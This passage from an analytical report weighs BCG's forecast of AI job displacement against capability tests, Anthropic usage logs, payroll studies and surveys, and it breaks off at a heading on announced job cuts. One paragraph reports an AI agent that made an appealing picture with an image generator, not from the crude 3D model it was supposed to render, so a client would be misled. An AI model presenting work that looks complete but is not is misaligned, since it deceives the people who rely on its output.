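If AI did meet the condition, amplified roles (5% of jobs) would become divergent and rebalanced roles (14%) would become substituted. In the reconstruction of BCG's arithmetic, with the same 60% average automation potential, the vulnerable share would then rise from 11–14% of US jobs to roughly 21–26%, or 34 to 43 million jobs, and the reshaped share would fall to 40–45%. Even the higher vulnerable share is probably too low for such a capable AI, because BCG would also have to count open-ended tasks as automatable, which would push more roles over the 40% cutoff.

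In BCG's defense, it stated its assumption and named the development that would overturn it, and few forecasters do either. But BCG treats that development as a distant possibility, and the tests suggest it should already be updating its figures.

### Why finishing a project isn't filling a job

The RLI's projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, so a success rate of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI could do 41.3% of jobs, or even of remote jobs. Scale Labs excluded anything that involves physical labour, direct contact with clients or results that take a long time to judge. This rules out customer service, so the RLI doesn't test the work of call centre representatives.

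The projects are also unusually well prepared. Scale Labs started with 550 and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. In most office jobs, part of the work is finding out what the client wants, getting missing files or noticing that a request makes no sense. An employee also remembers past projects and is available to deal with complaints after the work is delivered.

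Employers also need to trust the work. For one architecture project, the floor plan and bathroom renovation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the finished room. The picture should have come from the 3D model, but the agent made it separately with an image generator, and the model itself was crude and untextured. A client who saw only the picture would not have discovered the problem until the builders needed the model.

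AI can't yet take over checking the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its results matched those of human reviewers on older models. When it graded GPT-5.5, it passed 17.9% of the projects, while people passed 6.25%. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but passed far too many of the newest models' projects. An employer who relied on such a judge would accept a lot of bad work, so somebody with professional skills still has to check it.

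Demand for freelancers also does not fall by one project for every project that AI can do. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand is shifting between kinds of freelance work, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. This fits BCG's argument about expanding demand, but it may also reflect a temporary rush to install AI. OpenAI and Upwork both benefit from a hopeful account of AI and freelancing.

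### How Anthropic sorts conversations

Capability tests measure what AI can do when given a task, while the Anthropic Economic Index measures what people ask it to do. Anthropic uses software to classify conversations with Claude without staff reading them. The software matches each conversation to a task in O\*NET and sorts it by how the person and the AI divide the work.

Anthropic classifies a conversation as automation if the person hands over a task with little or no further input. This includes plain instructions, such as "translate this document", and what Anthropic calls feedback loops, such as asking for an edited email and then for a more casual version. It classifies a conversation as augmentation if the person learns something, works through a task with Claude or gets feedback on their own work. The difference is sometimes small. Asking for a more casual email counts as automation,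 but going back and forth over the wording counts as augmentation, even though both may produce the same email.

In its January 2026 report, Anthropic found that augmentation made up just over half of conversations on Claude.ai, its website for individual users. Automation dominated the traffic from companies that build Claude into their own software. BCG's distinction between divided and shared workflows looks similar, since a company that connects Claude directly to its systems has usually decided which steps don't need a person.

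The January split is probably out of date, because people now hand over longer pieces of work. In June, Anthropic (2026) compared how people produce the same things in ordinary chat (including Cowork, its agent for office work) and in Claude Code, its programming agent. For a blog post or article, the median chat involved 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one instruction from a person. Across all types of work, people left more of the decisions to the AI in Claude Code, and about two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks. A gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model.

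BCG treats substitution and augmentation as properties of a role, but they can also depend on the product. Someone can write the same article by working with AI at length in one product or by giving a single instruction in another. Some of what BCG classes as augmentation may therefore only reflect the tools people were using in early 2026.

The logs don't show whether AI replaces workers either, because Anthropic's categories describe conversations, while BCG's describe jobs. When a translator pastes in a document and corrects the result, the conversation counts as automation, but the translator still has a job. When a shop owner asks Claude to improve their own rough translation, the conversation counts as augmentation, even if they would otherwise have paid a translator.

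### Observed and theoretical exposure

Two Anthropic economists, Massenkoff and McCrory, used these logs to build a new exposure score in *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026). Theoretical exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could speed up, as in the scores by Eloundou and colleagues. "Observed exposure" counts a task only if a model could do it in theory and people already use Claude for it often enough at work. Automated use counts in full and augmented use counts half. Massenkoff and McCrory then weight the tasks by the share of working time each takes.

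The two scores can differ widely. In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. About 30% of US workers work in occupations with zero observed exposure. BCG's automation potential is also a theoretical measure, so the gap adds to doubts about BCG's date for the reshaping.

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. BCG puts software engineers and call centre representatives at opposite ends of its framework, expecting the first occupation to grow and the second to shrink. The official category of programmers is narrower than BCG's software engineers and involves more routine coding, which partly explains the mismatch. Still, heavy use of AI doesn't distinguish the occupations BCG expects to gain from those it expects to lose.

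### Whose work the logs record

The main objection to these measures is that they reflect who uses one company's product. Computer and mathematical occupations account for about 30% of Claude use but only 4% of US employment. A company whose customer service runs on another firm's model doesn't appear in the data. An occupation's observed exposure could therefore be too low because its workers prefer ChatGPT, so a low score doesn't show that AI fails at the work.

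The overall split between automation and augmentation has the same weakness. Anthropic classes about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations as personal on weekdays and almost half at weekends, so the January figure for Claude.ai includes requests for recipes and holiday plans. The users are also unusual, since only 12% of the people in Anthropic's linked survey sample were women. Those women automated 7.3 percentage points less than men after adjusting for occupation. If women used Claude as much as men, the automated share might be lower, and many of the clerical and customer service jobs that BCG considers vulnerable are held mostly by women.

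Anthropic also infers the occupation from the task, since it usually doesn't know who is typing. Managers made up 23% of the survey respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude mainly for tasks other than managing. Some of that could be work they used to give to an assistant or analyst. The logs would then show an analyst's task done with AI's help, even though the analyst is no longer involved.

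## What employment and pay records show

If AI is already changing jobs in the way BCG's model describes, employers' records should contain early signs of it. Three economists at Stanford University track employment by age and exposure to AI using the most detailed records, which come from ADP, the largest payroll company in the US. They find no widespread job loss, but employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations has fallen well behind that of others their age. Few researchers deny that hiring of young people in these occupations has dropped, but there is disagreement about how much of the drop AI caused.

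### The payroll study

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026) follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The paper sorts occupations into fifths by Eloundou's exposure scores and compares employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% over that period, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. Total US employment rose by 3.1%, according to the official payroll count. Firms that survive for five years tend to grow faster than average, and the sample also leans towards large firms and manufacturing.

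Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment since November 2022 has fallen by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and risen by about 10% in the other three-fifths. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89/110 = 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no such gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

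The 19% gap therefore combines an 11% fall in jobs with growth in less exposed work. Some of that growth has little to do with AI. For example, home health aides are in the least exposed fifth, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects healthcare support to grow faster than any other major group of occupations over the next decade. But this demand can't be the whole explanation, because experienced workers in less exposed occupations benefit from it too, and they haven't pulled ahead of experienced workers in exposed ones.

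### Fewer hires, not more departures

Employment in an age group can fall because employers hire fewer people or because more people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured both. Since 2022, hiring and departures have slowed at every age and level of exposure, which economists call a "low hire, low fire" labour market. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. If employers were dismissing young people to replace them with AI, departures from exposed jobs should have risen. The gap in young workers' employment between more and less exposed occupations comes from hiring, which fell further in the exposed ones.

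A study of unemployment insurance claims in California, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. But the payroll records fit the pattern described earlier for the job losses in BCG's estimate, in which employers shrink a role by not replacing people who leave.

The researchers also tested whether the type of AI use matters, using Anthropic's division of Claude conversations into automation and augmentation. They compared occupations on both kinds of use and on total use at the same time. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less where the automated share was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between occupations). This link weakened steadily with age. The augmented share had no clear link with employment growth for the young, but was associated with slightly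 faster growth for workers over 40.

This is the strongest evidence from employment records for the central idea of BCG's model, that substitution eliminates jobs and augmentation mostly doesn't. But it has the weaknesses of the logs it relies on. It also doesn't show what happens when AI helps people in a role with fixed demand, because nobody has yet divided these occupations by demand. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) acknowledges that its exposure measures leave out how customers respond to lower prices.

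Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. An experienced accountant, for example, knows which clients tend to leave out a bank account. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, but this relationship is not statistically significant when the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates.

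### Interest rates and timing

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) attribute the fall in job vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI to interest rates. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. They analysed 238 million US job postings and found that vacancies in these occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and then fell sharply. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March, eight months before ChatGPT was released.

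They also doubt that companies could have reacted to ChatGPT so fast. In an earlier version of the Stanford study, almost half the fall in young workers' employment in software and customer service had happened by June 2023. OpenAI didn't release a version of ChatGPT with data protection for companies until that August.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has conceded part of this. Its *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the figures every month, reports that with the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that causes other than AI probably account for the earlier part.

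The Stanford economists have a weaker case when they reject interest rates altogether as an explanation. They use estimates by Gregor Zens and two colleagues of how strongly each occupation reacts to rate changes, and find that the most sensitive occupations, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the gap unchanged. But Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same work for the opposite conclusion, because Zens and his colleagues also found that rate changes hit workers with easily automated tasks harder. The Stanford economists admit that the estimates predate 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods, so the estimates may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

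Iscenko and Curto Millet also point out that any hiring slowdown shows up first among young workers. If an occupation hires nobody for a year and dismisses nobody, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. So the age pattern alone can't show that AI is the cause. In reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the gap also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in occupations that need no degree, where exposed and less exposed jobs differ less in how much they depend on new hires.

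The Stanford team's main argument is that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. "Whatever it is," Brynjolfsson told Fortune, "it's not going away" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'It's not going away'*). The argument isn't conclusive, because a single lasting cut in hiring in 2022 could have widened the gap every year until 2026. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 25, hires only 22-year-olds, and nobody leaves the occupation. If it cuts hiring from 100 a year to 80, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks from 400 to 380 after one year, then to 360, 340 and finally 320, where it stays.

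Real employers also hire people aged 23 to 25, and some of their young staff leave, so the adjustment should take less than four years. Hiring would also have to stay low after interest rates came down. But the example suggests a test: the gap should stop widening about now if a one-off shock in 2022 caused it, but keep widening through 2027 if AI is the main cause and keeps improving.

The figures for the summer of 2026 are inconclusive. Richardson, ADP's chief economist, reported in the monthly *Canaries Dashboard* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July than a year before, the 34th month in a row with a year-over-year fall. In June Richardson had put the fall at 4.3%. In the least exposed jobs, employment for this age group was flat in both months. Among people aged 26 to 30, employment fell by 2.1% in highly exposed jobs in the year to July and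 rose by 1.8% in the least exposed. Some of the fall in this older group may be because fewer of them were hired into highly exposed jobs a few years earlier.

### Education, remote work and national surveys

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison, adjusting for several other explanations. The table shows the difference in employment growth since November 2022 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records going back to 2018.

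| Adjustment | Difference in growth |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote and hybrid work | −15 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points, not statistically significant |

Education makes the most difference to the gap. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves it. In the larger sample of firms, which starts in 2021, the same comparison reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 points could be due to chance.

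One possible explanation for this result is that the pandemic damaged students' education, making employers less keen on new graduates regardless of what AI could do. The adjustment would then be right to remove that effect. Another is that AI is especially good at what people learn at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The gap persists in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, which is hard to explain by worse college teaching. The true figure is probably between the adjusted and unadjusted ones, but we can't tell from these records where it falls.

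Remote work is a rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring, because new staff learn less when their colleagues are at home, which makes juniors less worth hiring. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. They used online profiles, with seniority ratings from Revelio Labs, which also supplied BCG's headcounts. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a fall. The results seem to differ because of the data, and neither source covers everyone.

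The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth grew 13 points less than in the least exposed fifth in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey of households, the difference was 2 points and could be zero. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ for education, health and public administration, where young people in exposed jobs did much better than others in the survey. Part of the difference between the sources comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents. Without the weights, the survey's overall gap is about 5 points.

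Young people have clearly lost ground in exposed jobs at banks, law firms and software companies, but 19% is probably too high for the whole country. Some young people may also have found similar work at new, small firms, which are nearly absent from the sample.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) does not settle whether AI is causing these changes. "We cannot yet answer that question definitively," the researchers write. They call their results descriptive and add that estimates which account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

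### Software developers

BCG's forecast requires employment of software engineers to hold or grow, and so far the total is still growing. *What is really happening to jobs*, a brief from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), cites Federal Reserve research from March 2026 finding that employment in coding-heavy occupations was still rising, though more slowly than before. Online postings for software developers also grew faster than postings for other occupations in the year to mid-2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 267,700 more software developers from 2024 to 2034, a rise of 15.8%, though it has since replaced those projections.

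The records by age fit BCG's description less well. According to the October 2026 update from Stanford Digital Economy Lab, employment of software developers since November 2022 had fallen a lot among those aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups, and grown among older developers. BCG puts software engineers in the amplified segment, but it predicts fewer juniors and more seniors for the divergent segment.

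The change among juniors began well before AI could reliably do system design, the ability that BCG thought would make engineers divergent. That makes sense if junior developers mostly wrote and tested routine code. BCG gives each role a single category, so it can describe an occupation in which AI replaces beginners and helps everyone else only by calling the whole occupation divergent.

Other causes could explain part of the fall among young developers. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped, and from 2022 a change in tax law prevented companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software. These causes can't explain the wider pattern, because the gap across all occupations is nearly the same when computer occupations are excluded.

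### Customer service representatives

Employment in customer service is falling, as BCG expects for call centre representatives. According to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026), customer service representatives led the losses among 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers exposed to AI. Together these occupations lost 0.2% of their jobs between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. Several of them had heavy losses for the second year.

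Wagedex's *The Largest-Employment US Occupations and What They Pay (2026)*, a compilation of official figures, lists 2,595,750 customer service representatives in May 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that their number would fall by 153,700, or 5.5%, between 2024 and 2034, which implies a drop from about 2.8 million to about 2.64 million. Employment may therefore have fallen below the projected 2034 level within a year, although the bureau compiles the two counts slightly differently.

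AI is one possible reason, but companies have also been moving customer service abroad and onto websites for decades. The official count doesn't separate these causes.

In the payroll records, the age pattern for customer service representatives resembles that of software developers. Employment fell noticeably among people aged 22 to 30 and grew among older ones. The older groups may have grown while the national total shrank because the ADP sample contains only full-time staff at firms that stayed with ADP for five years. It would miss a contractor that closed its call centre altogether.

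The two occupations show similar patterns by age, but total employment is still growing in software and shrinking in customer service. Exposure alone wouldn't have predicted this difference, since both are in the most exposed fifth. Customer service is also in the highest group of the bureau's new exposure ranking, according to TechInformed. BCG's argument about demand does predict the difference, which gives its model some support. But this is only one pair of occupations, and BCG chose them as examples when both trends were already under way.

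### The rest of the workforce

Studies of all workers mostly find little effect from AI. The Budget Lab at Yale, using the government's monthly household survey, found hardly any relationship between exposure to AI and changes in employment, and a follow-up that adjusted for other differences between occupations found the same. According to SIEPR, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth, which suggests that the labour market has weakened generally.

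These findings are consistent with the payroll study, which also finds only modest differences when workers of all ages are combined. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of its sample in November 2022, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths. These exposed young workers were about 4% of all workers, so even a large change among them would barely affect a national total. The monthly survey also has too few respondents to track such a small group reliably.

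Unemployment figures could also miss the problem because a graduate who can't get a job in marketing and works in a shop instead counts as employed. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) covers the summer of 2026, when many people expected graduates to struggle. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't rise significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but weren't looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly either. The survey used in the paper can't show how many graduates took work below their qualifications.

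### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

Comparing employers that adopted AI with those that didn't tests its effect more directly than comparing occupations. If AI is the cause, young people should fare worse mainly at the employers that adopted it.

The results conflict. In Denmark, young workers in exposed jobs have lost ground much as they have in the US. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, using detailed Danish records, found no difference in these changes between firms that encouraged their staff to use AI and firms that didn't. They had earlier found no effect on earnings or hours. In the US, however, Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger used résumés and job postings and found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. SIEPR also cites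 a study of company spending in which firms that bought AI grew by 10% over the following two years.

The Danish result is the strongest evidence against AI as the main cause, because the same age pattern appears there but AI adoption doesn't explain it. This evidence is limited, though, because encouraging staff to use a chatbot is very different from redesigning a process to need fewer people, which BCG considers necessary before jobs disappear. A firm might also stop hiring juniors because it expects to use AI later, and would then count as a non-adopter. The American comparisons may instead attribute too much to AI, since companies that adopt it early may be growing, or already moving towards senior staff, for unrelated reasons.

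Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because ADP removes firms' names from its records, so they compared states instead. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most for their size, and fell least in the states that use it least. But states with heavy use may also have more technology companies, so this is only weak support.

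### Pay

BCG also expects AI to affect pay, holding it down in substituted roles and perhaps raising it in amplified ones.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), Edlich and Slok of the investment firm Apollo find an effect on pay but none on employment. They used Claude logs to measure AI use in 321 occupations, then compared how pay changed after 2023 in heavy-use occupations and in the others. They report a 6.7% "decline in real wage growth" in the heavy-use occupations and conclude that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

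The wording could mean that yearly growth slowed slightly, for example from 3% to 2.8%, or that pay ended up 6.7% lower than it would otherwise have been. Edlich and Slok evidently mean the second, because they put the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is close to 6.7% of the average US wage, or about $4,700, based on the average of $69,770 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

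That is a lot to attribute to AI by 2025, and some of the detailed results are even harder to believe. The decline is 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% for service workers, but not significant for top earners. If service workers using AI had lost nearly a quarter of their expected pay within about two years, other records should show it.

The payroll study finds almost the reverse. Employment changed, but pay barely did. Base pay followed similar trends at every level of exposure. Among workers of all ages who stayed with the same employer, it grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Starting pay for young new hires had no clear relationship with exposure. The records leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, so a company could have cut total pay without the cut appearing in the data.

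The two studies are easier to reconcile on employment than on pay. Edlich and Slok measure whole occupations, in which growth among older workers can hide a decline among the young. But the studies still disagree about pay. A shift towards senior staff would normally raise an occupation's average pay, so it can't explain why Apollo finds a fall. ADP's figures are more convincing on base pay because they come directly from payrolls and cover individual workers, but differences in bonuses or overtime could still matter.

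BCG's prediction about pay therefore has little clear support so far. In software, the pay of developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than that of older developers after ChatGPT came out, but the difference had narrowed by 2026. The faster growth may also just mean that companies stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners. Not all economists expect pay to fall where AI replaces people. David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that if AI takes over the simple tasks in an occupation, fewer people may work in it, but those who stay may earn more because the remaining work takes more expertise.

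### What the records can test in BCG's forecast

The payroll gap gives a rough idea of how far the process has gone. The young workers in exposed occupations were about 4% of the ADP sample, and their employment is 21 points lower than if it had grown like that of their peers. That shortfall equals about 0.9% of all jobs in the sample, or roughly 1.5 million jobs if the same share is applied to BCG's 165 million. The number attributable to AI is probably lower, because the sample exaggerates the national gap and AI is only one possible cause. About half of the 1.5 million are jobs that employers never created rather than jobs that disappeared.

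BCG's estimate of 17 to 25 million eliminated jobs is at least eleven times as large. The difference doesn't refute the estimate, since BCG doesn't expect the losses until 2030 or 2031, but it doesn't offer much support either. A small shortfall among beginners could be the start of a much larger loss, or employers could keep hiring fewer juniors while total employment in exposed occupations keeps growing.

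Customer service employment should show whether BCG's forecast is right sooner than total US employment will. In the reconstruction of BCG's formula, a substituted role loses about 60% of its jobs. If that applied to all 2.6 million customer service representatives, about 1.6 million jobs would disappear, ten times the loss that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected for a whole decade. For that to happen in five years, employment would have to fall by about 17% a year. The official occupation is broader than BCG's call centre role, so a somewhat slower fall would still be consistent with the forecast. But if there are still more than 2 million representatives in May 2029, BCG's figure for the call centre role, its best-known example, will look far too high.

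BCG expects the total number of software engineering jobs to keep growing, so a sustained fall would contradict its forecast even if senior engineers did well. Its prediction that jobs in the "divergent" segment will lose junior workers first already has some support, but the clearest example is an occupation that BCG put in a different segment.

Payroll records can't test the claim that AI will reshape 50% to 55% of jobs by 2028 or 2029. A lab technician whose work has changed completely still has the same job title and possibly the same salary.

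## What workers and employers report

Finding out how far AI has already reshaped jobs requires asking workers or their employers. BCG has done this in a large survey, and the results seem at first to show that jobs are changing well ahead of schedule.

### BCG's survey

BCG's *AI at Work*, published in June 2026, covers 11,749 workers in 14 markets. According to BCG's press release, 72% of them say AI has already "considerably" changed the skills expected in their roles, 47% spend more time managing and directing AI than doing the work itself, and 61% believe AI agents could do at least half their job within three years.

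The survey's slides support weaker versions of all three claims. According to a footnote, the 72% are people who say AI "will significantly or moderately change" the skills their role requires, which includes moderate changes and, going by the tense, changes that haven't happened yet. The 47% agreed that their role had "shifted toward managing and directing AI". Someone who has started directing AI for an hour a day could agree with that while still doing the work themselves for the other seven. The 61% is a share of only the 9,923 respondents who use AI at least several times a week. If none of the others agreed, the share of the whole sample would be 52%. About half of all respondents said they had only a limited understanding of what AI agents are.

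Two other answers are closer to the April report's definition of a reshaped job because they concern the work itself. In the survey, 67% said AI had taken over simpler tasks and left them with complex, high-stakes work, and 52% said they spent more time reviewing and correcting AI's output. If these answers are accurate, AI had already reshaped more than half of the respondents' jobs by June 2026.

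The respondents' jobs are not representative of US jobs. About two thirds of the respondents are managers or leaders, and the rest are white-collar staff who manage nobody, whom BCG calls frontline employees. At most 1,014 respondents, or 9%, work in the US. The smallest companies in the sample have $100 million in yearly revenue. BCG's US estimate also covers truck drivers, care aides and corner shop staff.

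The reported share of employees who use AI depends heavily on the sample. In BCG's survey, 62% of American frontline employees use AI at least several times a week, which ties with France and Italy for the lowest share of any market. Frontline employees are also the group with the lowest use in BCG's American sample, yet their share is about twice the polling company Gallup's August 2026 figure of 32% for all US employees.

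The survey asks people whether their work has changed, while the April report counts jobs by how much of the work AI could do. The survey therefore can't confirm or refute the report's estimate of 50% to 55%.

BCG's survey is more useful as a record of change among office workers at large companies. The share of frontline employees who use AI regularly was 52% in 2024 and 51% in 2025, then rose to 74% in 2026. The share of regular users who say their company has built agents into its workflows rose from 13% to 30% in a year. If BCG recruited similar people each time, AI adoption sped up in the year before the latest survey.

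### How many Americans use AI at work

In a March 2026 household survey reported in the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 55% of workers said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, most often to look up information or technical help. Of those users, 24% had used it every day in the past week, 46% on some days and 30% not at all. This means about 13% of all workers used it daily that week and 39% used it at least once.

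Other surveys have similar findings to varying degrees. PwC's *Workforce Hopes and Fears Survey* (2026) also reports that 13% of US workers use generative AI daily. The accounting and consulting firm published the US results in March 2026 but surveyed people in July and August 2025, so they reflect earlier AI use. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026), a poll for the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, found that three in ten workers use AI at least weekly. SurveyMonkey's poll with the broadcaster CNBC (2026) found that three in ten use it daily.

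| Survey | Date | Every day | Weekly or more | At all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | July–August 2025 | 13% | – | – |
| U.S. Census Bureau | March 2026 | 13% | 39% (in the past week) | 55% |
| Gallup | August 2026 | 16% | 32% (a few times a week) | 53% |
| Ipsos | Published August 2026 | – | 30% | – |
| SurveyMonkey | Third quarter of 2026 | 30% | – | – |

SurveyMonkey's figure for daily AI use is nearly twice Gallup's for about the same time. The pollsters recruit people and word their questions differently, and the result evidently depends a lot on both. The Census Bureau uses a broad definition of AI that includes voice recognition. Still, three of the four estimates of daily use are between 13% and 16%.

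A worker can use AI every day without their job changing much, for example by asking a chatbot for a synonym each morning. AI can also change the work of people who never use it, such as a call centre representative who now gets only the angry callers. But in most occupations, a job has probably not changed much if the worker uses AI less than once a week. On that basis, AI had reshaped at most about two fifths of US jobs by March 2026.

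The hours people say they save suggest a much lower figure. The Census Bureau found that among people who had used AI in the past week, 25% saved less than an hour, 31% saved one to two hours, 15% saved three to four and 15% saved more than four. Most of the rest saved nothing, and 3% needed extra time. If the top group saved six hours on average, the mean is about two hours per user, or 0.8 hours per worker when non-users are included. That is 2% of a 40-hour week, compared with BCG's estimate of 40% for average automation potential.

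BCG's respondents report far larger savings, with 42% of frontline employees who use AI regularly saying they save at least a full workday every week. Differences in who answered explain some of this, but people are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them, as METR found with experienced developers. McKinsey's definition of reinvention requires six hours of new tasks, but by the Census Bureau's figures, only about 6% of all US workers save even four hours that they could spend on such tasks.

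In February 2026 Gallup asked 23,717 US employees about their workplaces. Of the 41% whose organisations had adopted AI, 27% said their workplace had changed in disruptive ways to a large or very large extent. That is about 11% of all employees. Gallup concluded that there was limited evidence of AI fundamentally changing how organisations work, even though frequent users said it made them more productive.

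BCG's forecast is for 2028 or 2029, and AI use is still growing. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that Gallup's figure for frequent use rose from 30% in the second quarter to 32% in August. If it kept rising two points a quarter, half of US employees would be using AI a few times a week by late 2028, which fits BCG's dates quite well. However, a two-point change could be mostly noise, and the growth would have to come from people who have had less use for AI so far. Ipsos found that roughly half of white-collar employees use AI at least a few times a month, but many of BCG's reshaped jobs are in enabled roles, such as clinical assistant, where people do much of the work on foot and by hand.

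### What employers expected and what happened

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) uses McKinsey's annual survey to compare how companies expected AI to change the size of their workforce with what they later reported. In the summer of 2025, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce total headcount over the next year. In May and June 2026, 14% said it had, and two thirds reported little or no change.

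Respondents had overestimated growth as well. In 2025, 13% expected AI to increase headcount, but in the second survey only 8% said it had. The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern, so the gap doesn't come from a change in who responded. McKinsey ran the second survey only 10 or 11 months after the first, so it may have missed a few late cuts, but hardly enough to explain a difference of 18 points.

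| AI's effect on total headcount | Expected in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Expected for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 32% | 14% | 39% |
| Little or no change | 43% | 66% | 43% |
| Increase | 13% | 8% | 10% |

If the new predictions come true at the same rate as the old ones, about 17% of organisations will report a decline by mid-2027, rather than the predicted 39%. The 17% figure may be too low, because the agents companies can buy in late 2026 are far better than those of mid-2025, and managers who predicted declines too early last year could now be right.

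The answers also allow a rough comparison with BCG's estimate of job losses. Fourteen percent of respondents reported a decline, with 8% putting it at 3% to 10% and 6% putting it higher. If the smaller declines averaged 6.5% and the larger ones 20%, AI removed about 1.7% of jobs in a year at organisations that use it, before counting any increases elsewhere. BCG's estimate of 10% to 15% over four to five years is 2% to 3.75% a year, so the reported losses are a little below the bottom of its range. But McKinsey's respondents work all over the world, most are senior managers, and a decline at a firm of 50 people counts as much as one at a firm of 50,000. They also judge for themselves how much of the decline AI caused.

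S&P Global, which surveys purchasing managers at businesses worldwide, puts the net effect of AI on employment at −5 points for the past year. Subtracting McKinsey's 14% from its 8% gives a similar result, −6, though the two are comparable only if S&P Global calculates its figure in a similar way. The businesses S&P Global surveyed expect the net effect to shrink to −2 points in 2026, while McKinsey's respondents expect more cuts than before.

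McKinsey's results fit BCG's view that companies have to redesign their processes before they can cut jobs. About three quarters of the companies that profit most from AI say they have fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. The first group is only 6% of respondents, so the overall share is about 28%. In BCG's *AI at Work*, 57% of respondents say their organisation is redesigning workflows from end to end. That figure includes redesigns still under way, which may explain part of the gap, and BCG's respondents also work for larger companies.

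Company size matters for BCG's timeline. The share of organisations that have moved AI agents beyond pilots rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with over $1 billion in revenue, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. One in five organisations limits its use of AI because of running costs, which BCG's formula for vulnerable jobs leaves out.

Companies also seem to lose much of the time individuals save. Eight in ten of McKinsey's respondents say AI makes them more productive, but only 37% say it has added anything to their organisation's profits, about the same share as a year earlier. In BCG's survey, 66% of frontline employees who regularly use AI get little or no guidance on what to do with the time they save. If ten people each save four hours a week, they free up the hours of one full-time position, but the employer can't cut that position until someone reorganises the work of all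 ten.

### Announced job cuts

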